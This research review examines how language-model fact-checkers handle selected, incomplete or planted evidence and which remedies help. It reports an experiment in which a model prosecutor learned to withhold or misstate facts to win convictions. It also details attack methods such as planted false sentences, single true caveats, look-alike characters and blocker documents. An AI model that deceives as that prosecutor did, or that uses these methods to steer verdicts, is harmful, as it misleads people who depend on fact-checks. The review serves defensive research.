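In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor earns a point for every conviction. The judge earns a point for each correct decision, so it should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

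The prosecutor's best strategy is to present every guilty defendant as guilty and to do the same for a share x of the innocent ones. The judge will convict as long as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) is at least 0.5, so x can be as high as 3/7, or 43%. The prosecutor then wins convictions against 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. The judge is right 70% of the time, no more often than if it had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

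Li and colleagues repeatedly improved the models' prompts, and the prosecutor learned to withhold, obscure or misstate the facts when that worked to its advantage. When the same judge played several rounds and could remember them, the prosecutor moved from honesty to deception, then settled at a fairly low rate of deception after the judge began to retaliate.

These results show what a model can learn to do as an advocate, but they show little about whether a model discounts selected evidence without being told to. The researchers put the main elements of the prosecutor's strategy into the judge's prompt because the theory assumes that the judge knows them. The prosecutor could also describe an innocent defendant as guilty, so the judge faced false statements as well as omissions. In a separate check, Li and colleagues fixed the sender's behaviour and found that the receiver learned to respond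 well, but the fixed senders revealed either everything or nothing.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to a test with a game called MixTalk. One language model knows the details of a job application, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to state. Another model, the receiver, estimates all the details and can pay to check some of the statements. One measure, pessimism, is how far the receiver's estimate of an omitted detail falls below that detail's average value. A receiver that ignored the omission would score zero, and one that treated it as bad news would score above zero.

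Assuming the worst about an omitted detail isn't always the best response in MixTalk, however, because senders pay for every detail they state and may omit one to save money. Receivers also know the sender's objective and the average values from the start, whereas an ordinary verifier isn't told who chose its passages or why. Across the tournaments, models that were good at persuading were often poor at resisting persuasion. Giving receivers a summary of strategies that had worked in earlier games made them more robust.

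Searches of arXiv found no direct test of whether language models give less weight to evidence that someone has selected. A simple test would give a model the same two supporting items three times, describing them as a random draw, the best two of four, and the best two of ten. A model that fully accounted for selection would put the claim's probability near 0.84, 0.72 and 0.54, while one that ignored it would give the same answer each time. A fourth condition could omit the description, as most fact-checking prompts do, and name only the sender.

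Two findings suggest that recognising selection might not be enough. In Xu's experiments, models often listed evidence against a verdict and gave that verdict anyway. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that, on problems with logical constraints, models adopted suggested answers at rates of 93% to 100% even after working out that the answers were invalid. Neither study tested true evidence chosen by an interested party, so applying these findings to selection is a guess.

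### Right about the packet, wrong about the world

Suppose a verifier answers "supported" whenever it sees two supporting items, and its developers test it on 100 claims, half of them true, with two randomly drawn items of evidence for each. On average, it answers "supported" on 29 claims and is wrong on about 16% of those, which matches its stated confidence of 0.84. Then an interested party supplies the two most supportive items out of ten for each claim. The verifier still reads every item correctly and still reports a confidence of 0.84, but it now answers "supported" on about 93 claims and is wrong on 46% of those.

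A test on AVeriTeC's own evidence would not reveal the problem of incomplete evidence, because the reference label is based on the packet that annotators assembled. The dataset's "cherry-picking" label doesn't cover this problem either, because it applies to claims that leave something out. Telling a verifier to use only the supplied passages is a sensible guard against reliance on model memory, but it can make the problem worse if it also stops the verifier from considering what is missing.

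Even a careful reading of the passages can't correct for selection unless the verifier also has information about who chose them, how many others were available and whether it can search for those itself. Without that information, the verifier may correctly find that the passages support a claim that is false, and a reader who sees only the one-word verdict is likely to take it as a judgment of the claim itself.

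## Can an attacker steer the verdict by controlling part of the evidence?

An attacker can remove evidence, choose which genuine items to supply, or add true or false statements. The aim may be a wrong verdict of "supported" or "refuted", or a needless abstention, which suits an attacker who prefers no verdict to an unfavourable one.

Suppose Millbrook library cut its hours in 2024, and the evidence packet holds the newspaper article that reported the cut. The right verdict on the claim is "supported". The managers can change the packet in several ways.

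| What the managers do | Example | What a careful reader would now answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an item | Get the article taken out of the archive | NEI |
| Choose among genuine items | Send the annual report and leave out the article | Refuted |
| Add a true item | Add a note that the library still opens six days a week | Supported, as before |
| Add a false item | Add an invented council notice denying any cut | Conflicting |

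Only the added true statement should leave the verdict unchanged. In the other cases the evidence itself is different, so even a verifier that reads the evidence it is given perfectly will reach the verdict the managers want.

### Hiding the evidence

The earliest experiments used classifiers trained on FEVER, before language models took over the task. Atanasova and colleagues' classifiers detected missing dates most easily and had the most trouble detecting missing adverbial phrases, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025).

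Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, assumed an attacker who tampers with Wikipedia. Their main verifier, built on the language model BERT, searched the altered collection and based its verdict on the five highest-ranked sentences it found. The attacker changed at most five sentences per claim when hiding evidence, and added two when planting it. The table shows how often the verdict matched the reference label.

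| Change to the evidence | Supported claims | Refuted claims | NEI claims | Changed verdicts that became NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 71% | 72% | – |
| Paraphrase without the relevant detail replaces the original | 51% | 54% | – | 84% |
| Same sentence in look-alike characters replaces the original | 40% | 50% | – | 84% |
| New sentence on a similar topic replaces the original | 30% | 47% | – | 88% |
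| Paraphrase sits beside the original | 89% | 71% | – | – |
| False rewording of the evidence sits beside the original | – | 38% | – | 2% |
| Newly written false sentences sit beside the original | – | 42% | 32% | 4% |

When the attacker hid evidence, most of the changed verdicts became NEI. For the paraphrases, NEI is often the right verdict on the evidence that remained. The paraphrases were meant to contain nothing false, but some left out the detail that settled the claim. These NEI verdicts count as errors because the reference labels are based on the original Wikipedia.

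The look-alike characters, by contrast, hide the evidence from the verifier but not from its readers. The software can't match the characters to words it knows, while a person inspecting the packet sees the original sentence, which settles the claim, next to a verdict of NEI.

Hiding evidence worked only when the attacker could replace the original text with a paraphrase. Adding the paraphrase beside the original changed almost nothing. If several independent sources settle a claim, the attacker would therefore have to alter all of them.

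Current language models might resist this attack because they answer from memory, as Llama 3.1 8B may have done in the deletion tests. Hiding evidence is less likely to make such a verifier abstain, but its verdicts aren't based on the evidence presented with them.

### Showing only one side

If all the evidence points the same way, an attacker who can only remove evidence usually can't get a wrong verdict from a careful reader, because no evidence supports the wrong side. If there is real evidence on both sides, the attacker can remove one side's evidence, so that a claim that should be judged "conflicting" appears to be settled.

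Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test this case, and their verifier had no "conflicting" label. A direct test would give a current model only the passages on one side of packets that people had judged two-sided, and let it answer NEI. The available measurements come from experiments without an attacker, so the size of the effect has to be inferred.

In Xu's results, GPT-5.6 Terra gave true-or-false verdicts on 29% of conflicting claims and judged 80% of settled claims correctly. If removing the evidence on one side made a conflicting claim look settled, the model's rate of true-or-false verdicts would rise to roughly 80%, and nearly all of those verdicts would favor the attacker's side.

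The estimate is probably too high. The evidence left after removing the opposing passages may be weaker than the evidence for a settled claim, and a model with a strict standard of proof would then answer NEI. Also, some of AVeriTeC's "conflicting" claims are cherry-picked claims with no opposing passage to remove.

### Adding one true statement

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, added a single sentence without removing any of the original evidence. They tested 18 language models on 1,000 medical questions, each with a research abstract, and on 1,000 code samples, half of which contained a security flaw. The added sentence appeared as an extra line in the abstract or as an analyst's note beside the code. It was meant to follow from the existing evidence but cast doubt on the step from that evidence to the conclusion.

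In one case, the code had a flaw that would let an outsider insert content into a web page. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, correctly called the code vulnerable with a confidence of 0.93. It then received the added note, which stated that a different operation stayed within its allotted memory. This was true but irrelevant to the flaw, and Luna changed its verdict to safe with a confidence of 0.98.

The researchers counted only questions that a model had initially answered correctly. Luna wrote up to ten sentences for each question, and the attack succeeded if any one of them, added alone, changed the answer. Averaged over both tasks, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of questions for the proprietary models and 80.0% for the open-weight ones.

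| Models | Task | Accuracy before the attack | Answers changed by the first sentence | Answers changed by any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight proprietary | Medical | 71% | 19% | 58% |
| Eight proprietary | Code | 64% | 24% | 52% |
| Ten open-weight | Medical | 65% | 26% | 67% |
| Ten open-weight | Code | 54% | 60% | 93% |

The figures for ten attempts overstate what one sentence can do, because the attacker saw the model's replies and kept whichever sentence worked. In a separate test on ten of the models, Luna chose one sentence without seeing any replies. That sentence changed 27% to 57% of the medical answers and 21% to 83% of the answers about code, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate on both tasks.

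The 93% for open-weight models on code probably also overstates the attack's effect. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and these models were right 54% of the time. Many of the correct answers that the attack overturned were probably lucky guesses that almost any prompt could have changed.

Hu and colleagues ran a control experiment to measure how much of the effect came from the content of the sentence. They used 100 questions from each task, with Luna as both attacker and target, and allowed three attempts. Sentences aimed at the decisive step changed 55% of the medical answers, compared with 27% for caveats about a side issue and 11% for neutral restatements of the evidence. On code the figures were 37%, 21% and 28%, and the difference between aimed and neutral sentences could be due to chance (p = 0.136). The medical result is therefore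 stronger evidence that a well-placed true caveat misleads models. On code, repeating a detail may be enough to draw a model's attention away from the flaw.

Hu and colleagues explain the medical result with a simple model of the decision. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.2, and one inference from the evidence contributes 0.5 to that lead. A sentence that weakens the inference by a fraction *t* reduces the lead by 0.5*t*, so the answer changes once *t* exceeds 0.4. One sentence can therefore change the answer when the lead is small and depends heavily on a single inference. They did not measure these quantities inside the language models, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

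Also, some of the added statements may have been false. Luna checked the sentences that had succeeded against it, and judged that the source supported 88% of the medical ones and 96% of those about code. But its instructions let it accept reasonable interpretations as well as explicit facts, and because the same model wrote the sentences, it may have missed its own mistakes.

#### Were the models misled or made cautious?

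The medical questions allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", and Hu and colleagues counted any departure from the reference label as a successful attack. A model that moved from "yes" to "maybe" after reading a caveat about a small sample counts as misled, although it had abstained. The researchers do not report how many answers moved to "maybe". The medical figures therefore combine wrong verdicts with abstentions, a few of which some readers would call reasonable.

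The code task had no option to abstain, so every changed verdict was wrong. The ten-attempt attack made GPT-5.6 Terra change 49% of its correct flaw reports to "safe" and 39% of its correct "safe" verdicts to false alarms. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have missed 71% of these errors.

Asking other models for a second opinion did not help either. The researchers put Luna in a team with two open-weight models and gave all three the altered evidence. They selected cases in which the added sentence had already misled Luna. Before discussion, the team's majority answer was right in 232 of these cases and wrong in another 232. After discussion, 55 of the right answers had become wrong, and only 11 of the wrong answers had become right. All three models read the added sentence, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. No team discussed unaltered evidence, so the experiment can't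 separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of discussion.

### Adding false statements

In the FEVER experiments, adding false text to the evidence caused wrong verdicts much more often than adding true text. When Abdelnabi and Fritz planted sentences that agreed with a false claim, accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71% to 38%, even though the genuine evidence was still in the collection. Hardly any of the changed verdicts became "not enough information" (NEI).

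Planting evidence against true claims worked less well. For the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, the verifier received the original sentence confirming it and three invented ones that named Columbia Pictures. It still answered "supported", though its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the classifiers looked for any passage that agreed with the claim and gave little weight to those that disagreed. This would explain why planted evidence misled the same verifier when it supported a false claim but not when it contradicted a true one. The verifier's training on FEVER had not included contradictory evidence.

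Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more polished fabrications in *The Facade of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty, and invent supporting evidence for each. Other runs of GPT-4.1 then criticised and revised the evidence over several rounds. Seven language models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), and the average rating rose by 93.0% when they were shown the invented evidence. The table gives GPT-5's average ratings.

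| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Invented by an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Invented, after one round | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Invented, after three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

Evidence from the earlier method slightly lowered GPT-5's ratings of the medium and hard claims, so the presence of supporting text was not enough to raise them. The revised evidence did raise its ratings, but the percentage increase is a poor guide to the size of the change because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's rating of the easy claims rose by 140% and still ended below the midpoint.

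The scale has no separate answer for insufficient or conflicting evidence. A rating of 3 could mean that a model finds the evidence inconclusive, that it sees a conflict between the evidence and what it remembers, or that it half believes the claim. These results therefore can't show how often the models would have declined to give a verdict if they had had that option. Other attack studies share this limitation. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) rewords the claim instead of the evidence and leaves out NEI claims.

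Whether the higher ratings are errors depends on the task. VitaminC requires a verifier to follow an invented sentence even when it contradicts a known fact, so by that standard a model that believed the fabricated evidence was correct. Wan and colleagues asked the models how credible each claim was, so a model could reasonably have used its own knowledge too. People might have done no better, since expert reviewers gave the invented evidence an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5% of the items credible.

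An attacker can also fabricate a passage saying that no evidence for a claim exists. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, generated false evidence against the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave. One invented sentence reported that internal audits had found no record of such a campaign. A verifier that treats missing records as refutation, as AVeriTeC allows when the claimed event would surely have left a record, would be especially vulnerable to such a sentence.

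### Making a verifier decline

An attacker who wants a fact-checker to abstain doesn't need to persuade it that the claim is true or false. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed that adding a single "blocker" document to a collection could stop a question-answering system from answering a particular question. They did not test fact-checkers, but a fact-checker that searches an open collection has the same weakness.

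Genuine documents might have a similar effect. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an attack that adds real, on-topic web articles that neither support nor refute the claim, which made it much harder for search programs to find the useful evidence. If that evidence never reaches the packet, NEI is the right verdict on the passages that do, but the survey does not report how many verdicts became NEI.

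An attacker can also plant passages that contradict the genuine evidence, and the success of this attack depends on how readily the verifier abstains. Suppose four genuine passages refute a claim and the attacker adds passages that support it. The verifier gives every passage equal weight and takes a side only if that side leads by at least *m* passages. The attacker needs 5 − *m* planted passages to make the verifier abstain, because that cuts the lead below *m*. Reversing the verdict takes 4 + *m*, because the planted passages must themselves lead by *m*.

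| Lead the verifier requires | Planted passages needed to make it decline | Planted passages needed to reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |

The number of planted passages needed to force a false verdict and the number needed to force an abstention always add up to nine. Each extra passage that the verifier requires raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one, so a builder who adjusts the threshold can only choose which failure to make easier. If a false verdict does far more harm than no verdict, as for the newsroom that sets Chow's penalty for declining at 0.05, the last row is the best choice, although a single planted passage is then enough to make the system abstain.

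Real verifiers do not count passages, but the tradeoff probably applies to them too. If planted contradictions work like real ones, the longer prompt that made GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 less likely to overcommit in Xu's experiments would also have made it much easier for an attacker to make them abstain. No one has tested this with planted passages, which a model might find less convincing than genuine ones.

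A model that overcommits, giving a verdict when it should abstain, is harder to silence with planted evidence, but it may side with that evidence instead. Cheng and colleagues found that older models tended to favour the answer they already remembered, so the protection would be weakest for new or obscure claims, which models remember little about.

The pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues is among the more cautious, because its rule on conflicting marks lets a single planted passage block a verdict if the judge counts it as evidence. The rule also prevents a false verdict, but only while a genuine opposing passage stays in the packet. If an attacker's passages filled all eight places in the packet, nothing there would contradict them, and the program could accept the false verdict.

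### How much of the evidence does an attacker need?

The attacks differ greatly in how much they must change the evidence. The table gives the smallest change for which each study reports a clear effect. The effect sizes cannot be compared across studies because the systems and tasks differ.

| Attacker's change | Share of the evidence | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a relevant sentence with look-alike characters | One sentence per claim | Accuracy on supported and refuted claims together fell from 80% to 54% | Abdelnabi and Fritz |
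| Adds a false sentence | One sentence per claim | Accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71% to 44% | Abdelnabi and Fritz |
| Adds a true sentence, chosen without seeing replies | One sentence beside a full abstract | GPT-5.6 Terra changed 27% of its correct medical answers | Hu and colleagues |
| Invents the evidence | All of it | GPT-5's average rating of hard false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 | Wan and colleagues |
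| Adds false sentences to a large collection | 3.1% to 7.4% of the collection | 7% to 35% of the retrieved sentences were false | Qazi and colleagues |

The share of a collection that an attacker controls is a misleading measure of their influence, because the verifier reads only what the search returns. Qazi and colleagues wrote five false sentences for each claim in the training data, so the sentences closely matched the searches. In the worst case, false text made up 7.4% of the collection but 35.2% of the retrieved sentences. An attacker targeting one claim could therefore supply much of the evidence retrieved for it by adding a negligible amount of text to Wikipedia.

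The same study reports that training its verifier on evidence containing false sentences cut the verifier's F1 score by as much as 46.9% in relative terms, even though the test claims came with clean evidence. This measures the damage from contaminated training data, not how easily an attacker can steer a verdict. The verifier was also a small classifier, not a large language model, and neither of the study's label sets included NEI.

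Qazi and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on language models that receive evidence directly, in which five malicious passages per question made GPT-4 give the attacker's chosen answer in 90% to 99% of cases. They also cite an estimate that inserting malicious content into widely used collections, including snapshots of Wikipedia, would cost less than $60. Many more people can therefore add evidence than hide it, because hiding it requires control over the sources that settle the claim.

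## Which remedies reduce unwarranted verdicts, and what do they cost?

A builder can try to reduce unwarranted verdicts by changing the verifier's options, its decision rules or its training. Most of these changes also reduce the number of correct verdicts on claims that the evidence settles, so the table gives both effects.

| Remedy | System | Took a side where it should have abstained | Right on settled claims | Study |
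|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "conflicting" to the options | Panel of three | 89% → 19% | 95% → 78% | Xu |
| Let one vote for "conflicting" block a verdict | Panel of three | 19% → 10% | 78% → 67% | Xu |
| Withhold verdicts with confidence below 0.90 | Panel of three | 19% → 11% | 78% → 65% | Xu |
| Answer "conflicting" if a separate check finds mixed evidence | Panel of three | 19% → 10% | 78% → 65% | Xu |
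| List the evidence on both sides first | GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% → 18% | False "conflicting" labels: 9% → 20% | Xu |
| Take the majority of five readings | Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% → 27% | 70% → 75% | Pavlíček and colleagues |
| Use a Tribunal instead of a judge | Qwen 3.5 9B | 14% → 13% | 70% → 62% | Pavlíček and colleagues |
| Let a Tribunal's verdict replace the judge's | Qwen 3.5 9B | 14% → 19% | All claims: 62% → 65% | Pavlíček and colleagues |
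| Train on packets without the evidence, FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% → 1% | 96% → 96% | Deng and colleagues |
| The same training, Climate-FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 92% → 4% | 85% → 75% | Deng and colleagues |

Figures in the third column can be compared only within a study. Xu's figures are for the 150 conflicting claims. The Tribunal figures are for the 300 packets of substitute passages, except that the vote of five is scored on the 45 NEI claims. For the training method, the column gives the share of correct verdicts that the model still gave after the first deletion of evidence, compared with the share for a model trained the same way on complete evidence only.

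### Changing the panel's options and voting rule

Offering "conflicting" as an answer had by far the largest effect on the panel. With only "supported", "refuted" and NEI to choose from, the three models answered "supported" or "refuted" on 133 of the 150 conflicting claims. With the fourth label, they did so on 28. The panel also lost 17 of its 95 correct verdicts on the 100 settled claims, because the models sometimes answered "conflicting" when the evidence pointed one way.

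Majority voting slightly increased unwarranted verdicts in the three-label version. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone took a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims, while the panel did so on 88.7%. Voting made no difference on the conflicting packets that Xu built from VitaminC.

In the four-label version, nearly half of the panel's unwarranted verdicts came from two models outvoting a third that had abstained. Xu therefore tried letting the panel take a side only if no model answered "conflicting". Unwarranted verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 28 to 15, but correct verdicts on settled claims also fell, from 78 to 67.

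A check based on Claude Haiku 4.5's separate breakdown of each claim did about as well as the 0.90 confidence threshold. If Haiku marks any part of the claim as mixed, a program changes the panel's verdict to "conflicting". The check caught 13 of the 28 unwarranted verdicts but also found mixed evidence in 21 of the 100 settled claims. When Xu used a fixed rule to derive the verdict from the marks alone, without the panel, accuracy on settled claims fell to 39%. The rule couldn't weigh the parts of a claim by importance.

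Xu combined confidence and the breakdown because they flag partly different errors, but the combination did not reliably improve on the threshold alone. When each system gave verdicts on 29% of all claims, 22.0% of the combined system's verdicts were wrong, compared with 20.7% for the threshold alone. At 26%, the combined system's error was about four points lower. Which system has the lower error depends on where the builder sets the thresholds, and the sample is too small to choose them well.

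These trade-offs would be worse on AVeriTeC's full development set, where few claims have conflicting evidence. At the panel's rates, adding the label would prevent about 27 unwarranted verdicts on those claims and lose about 73 correct verdicts. Under Chow's penalties, with a penalty of *d* for every abstention, adding the label is worthwhile only if *d* is below 27/(27 + 73), or about 0.27. The rule that lets one model block a verdict would prevent about three more unwarranted verdicts and lose another 47 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is below about 0.07. Both remedies also prevent a few errors on other claims, which would raise these limits somewhat. Both would still suit a newsroom with *d* = 0.05, but probably neither would suit a tool that sorts claims for human checkers at *d* = 0.4.

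### Listing both sides before the verdict

Xu's experiment also shows how much it helps to have models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. The table compares the results with those of the same models without a list.

| Model | Conflicting claims where it took a side, before | After | Change in false "conflicting" labels per 100 settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | +11 |
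| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | −5 |

Three of the four models took a side less often, and gpt-oss-120b did so with no measurable downside. GPT-5.6 Terra improved the most, but its false "conflicting" labels more than doubled. Xu concludes that Terra had mostly become more likely to answer "conflicting" in general. Mistral Small 4's changes could be due to chance.

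Xu also reports that the list corrected 24 of Terra's 44 unwarranted verdicts, 20 of Sonnet's 45, 30 of gpt-oss-120b's 72 and 14 of Mistral's 32. These figures overstate the remedy's benefit because they leave out claims on which a model abstained before but took a side afterwards. The totals in the table imply about seven such claims for Terra, eight for Sonnet, 16 for gpt-oss-120b and 19 for Mistral. Much of the change in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

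### Five readings or several roles

Pavlíček and colleagues compared two ways of using more computation on the same packet. In one, the vote of five, the judge reads the packet five times with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict is final. A tie counts as NEI. With this method, the 9B judge's correct verdicts rose from 186 to 196 of 300 claims, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), using about five times as many tokens.

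The vote did not reduce unwarranted verdicts. The judge and the vote were each right on 33 of the 45 NEI claims, and the vote was right on one fewer of the conflicting claims. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from refuted claims, where correct verdicts rose from 74 to 83. Passage order alone changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of claims. Repeated readings reduce that effect, but they do not change the judge's tendency to choose a side.

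The other option is the Tribunal, in which two model roles propose quotations and an auditor reads them without knowing which side they were meant to help. The second role looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the first one's reply. The verdict is "supported" or "refuted" if findings on only one side pass the audit, and "conflicting" if findings on both sides pass and nothing in the evidence resolves them.

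Used alone, the 9B Tribunal was right on 164 claims, 22 fewer than the single judge, because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had got right. The Tribunal also gave fewer wrong verdicts other than NEI, 36 against the judge's 50. The 27B judge gave only 28 such verdicts with a single call, but it was right on 12 fewer claims than the Tribunal.

Pavlíček and colleagues therefore also let the Tribunal's verdict replace the judge's only where the Tribunal reached one. This improved every judge by 3.0 to 10.0 points, depending on the models. But each version also overturned six to eight correct verdicts, or 3.8 to 5.1 per hundred, exceeding the limit of two that the researchers had set in advance.

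However, replacement increases unwarranted verdicts. The Tribunal never returns NEI, and only two of its 958 verdicts in the study were "conflicting", so it can turn the judge's NEI into "supported" or "refuted" but almost never the reverse. On the packets of substitute passages, replacement raised the 9B judge's verdicts from 43 to 58 of 300. The gains from replacement therefore come from correcting wrong verdicts and needless abstentions on settled claims. The cautious 27B judge gained the most, ten points, which brought it to 186 correct verdicts, the same number that the 9B judge reached alone.

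The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, while two with the same proposing models but auditors of different sizes did so on 72% to 75%. A builder who can choose only one model carefully should choose the auditor, and should test it as a judge first. Gains were larger when the judge and auditor differed in how readily they gave verdicts, as when the 9B model audited findings from the 27B model. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's.

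Higher accuracy doesn't show that the quoted findings justify the verdicts. In an earlier comparison on 100 claims with archived web pages, replacement corrected three of the judge's verdicts. The researchers read the findings behind those corrections and found that two of the three rested on unsound reasoning.

### Training on packets without their evidence

Training can make a verdict depend more closely on the packet. Deng and colleagues call their method REAL. They start from FEVER claims whose label is "supported" or "refuted" and turn each into two training examples. The first pairs the claim with the full document and teaches the model to return the correct verdict and cite the evidence. The second removes the evidence sentences and teaches the model to answer NEI and cite nothing. The training loss adds the two parts:

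Loss = −log P(correct verdict and citations | claim, full document) − log P(NEI, no citations | claim, document without the evidence)

A model that repeats its verdict after the evidence has gone does well on the first term and badly on the second.

The method needs complete evidence annotations. If annotators overlooked a supporting sentence, it would remain in the second example and teach the model to answer NEI when the evidence is there. Deng and colleagues had three other language models look for missed sentences and added those that a majority found.

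The fairest baseline for measuring how much accuracy REAL loses is the same training on full documents only. After REAL training, Llama 3.1 8B kept 1% to 8% of its correct verdicts after the first deletion, depending on the dataset, compared with 86% to 92% after training on full documents only. REAL lowered accuracy on the full evidence by 0.4 points on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 2.2 on Check-COVID and 9.9 on Climate-FEVER.

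Deng and colleagues write that the better use of evidence doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true relative to the untrained model, since accuracy on Climate-FEVER rose from 69% to 75% after REAL, but ordinary training would have raised it to 85%. Some of the ten-point gap may be warranted abstentions. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources, and a model that can fill gaps from memory would match more labels without having the evidence for them. Nobody has checked these claims by hand to find out.

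Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's own NEI claims, so the results don't show how the trained model handles a passage that was never sufficient. The results also don't cover conflicting evidence, because the model wasn't trained to handle it.

### Renaming the people and places

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reliance on memory that requires no training. Software finds the people, organisations, places and dates in a question and its evidence, consistently replaces each name with an invented one of the same type, and shifts dates by up to ten years. The model answers the original question and three such copies. A program then changes the invented names in the answers back and keeps the original answer only if the answers to at least two of the three copies match it.

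For example, the model was asked which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, given a passage that says he spent much of his career as a winger. It answered "winger" in all five ordinary runs. With Bale renamed, it answered "winger" once and twice replied that there was no information. The system therefore abstained, which was correct because the passage doesn't cover the final season.

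The researchers tested the method on FEVER claims, a third of them labeled "not enough information" (NEI), with three Wikipedia articles as evidence for each claim. Accuracy in the table includes correct abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, Twin Worlds | Abstained, plain prompt | Abstained, Twin Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62.6% | 65.5% | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.4% | 66.8% | 17% | 39% |
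| Mistral Small | 49.5% | 58.6% | 65% | 48% |

The renaming test can only withhold answers, so it can't by itself explain why the model abstains less in the last row. Something else, perhaps the prompt for the first answer, must differ between the two conditions, and it may also explain part of the gains in the other rows. The reference labels are also doubtful here, because annotators assigned them at least seven years before the 2025 copy of Wikipedia that the articles come from.

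The method did much better on 200 hard questions that the evidence didn't answer, drawn from four datasets. It abstained on 71% of them. Methods based on agreement between repeated answers and on a model's rating of whether the evidence was sufficient abstained on only 9% and 11%, but the researchers had chosen the questions because those two signals favoured answering. The best of the other methods, which abstained on 31%, is a fairer comparison. The set contains no answerable questions, so it can't show how many correct answers the method would have withheld.

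Renaming works better for questions whose answer is a name than for verdicts. The word "refuted" contains no name to translate back, so the test only checks that the verdict stays the same after renaming. A verifier that answers "supported" whenever a passage shares many words with the claim would pass, because the renamed passage and claim still share many words. A verifier that consistently sides with one of two conflicting reports would also pass. The method needs four model calls per claim, which took three to four seconds on average.

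### Stopping when the evidence is enough

A verifier can also collect evidence piece by piece and abstain if it never has enough. Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) built such a system in *MiniVer-V* for claims about 195 short videos, mostly from Chinese platforms. The evidence for each video includes written descriptions of its frames, a transcript and web search results. A language model scores every piece for relevance, and the system forms a pool of up to ten pieces, at least three of them from the web. It adds pieces from the pool until the evidence meets a sufficiency threshold, then gives a verdict. If the pool runs out first, it answers "insufficient", which is the correct label for 59 of the videos.

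With Claude Sonnet 4, the system used an average of 4.5 pieces of evidence per claim, compared with 27.7 when the model read everything. Its macro F1 was 0.510 against 0.518, a difference that could be due to chance. It found nearly twice as many of the cases with insufficient evidence as the same search did when it had to give a verdict once the pool ran out. GPT-5.5 reduced the evidence used by a similar amount, and the open model Qwen 2.5 72B achieved only part of that reduction. A macro F1 of about 0.5 is low for three labels, so these results are better evidence that the system reads efficiently than that its verdicts are reliable.

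A sufficiency threshold could make verdicts on conflicting evidence worse. On the two-sided library packet, the annual report is enough to refute the claim, so a system that reads it first would stop before reading the newspaper article. The benchmark has no "conflicting" label, so its scores wouldn't show this problem.

### Which remedies would help against selected evidence?

Suppose the managers of Millbrook library supply the annual report and leave out the newspaper article. A "conflicting" option doesn't help, because nothing in the packet conflicts. Listing the evidence for and against the claim leaves one side empty, the Tribunal can quote the report accurately, and renaming the library doesn't change the verdict. A model trained with REAL also answers "refuted", since the packet contains evidence for that verdict. Each check works as intended but passes the misleading packet, because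 none can detect missing evidence.

The verifier needs evidence that the person posting the claim didn't choose. Among the MiniVer-V videos, Chen and colleagues describe genuine footage of a flood paired with a claim that names the wrong city and year. The pictures and narration agree with each other, but the poster controls both, so only an outside report can show the error. When the researchers removed parts of the evidence in turn, they found that the web results were indispensable for judging whether claims were true.

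The system searches twice for each claim, once with the claim's own words and once with added terms such as "fact check" or "debunk". The second query is a simple search for counter-evidence, but the overall scores combine both searches, so they don't measure how much the second one contributes.

A verifier that searches for counter-evidence is also selecting evidence, and if it ignores this it can make a new kind of error. In the earlier example, ten items of evidence exist and each points the right way with probability 0.7. Suppose the sender shows the two items most favourable to the claim and the verifier searches for two that oppose it. Both find their two items for 85% of true claims and 85% of false ones, so a verifier that answered "conflicting" whenever it had both pairs would give that answer for most claims.

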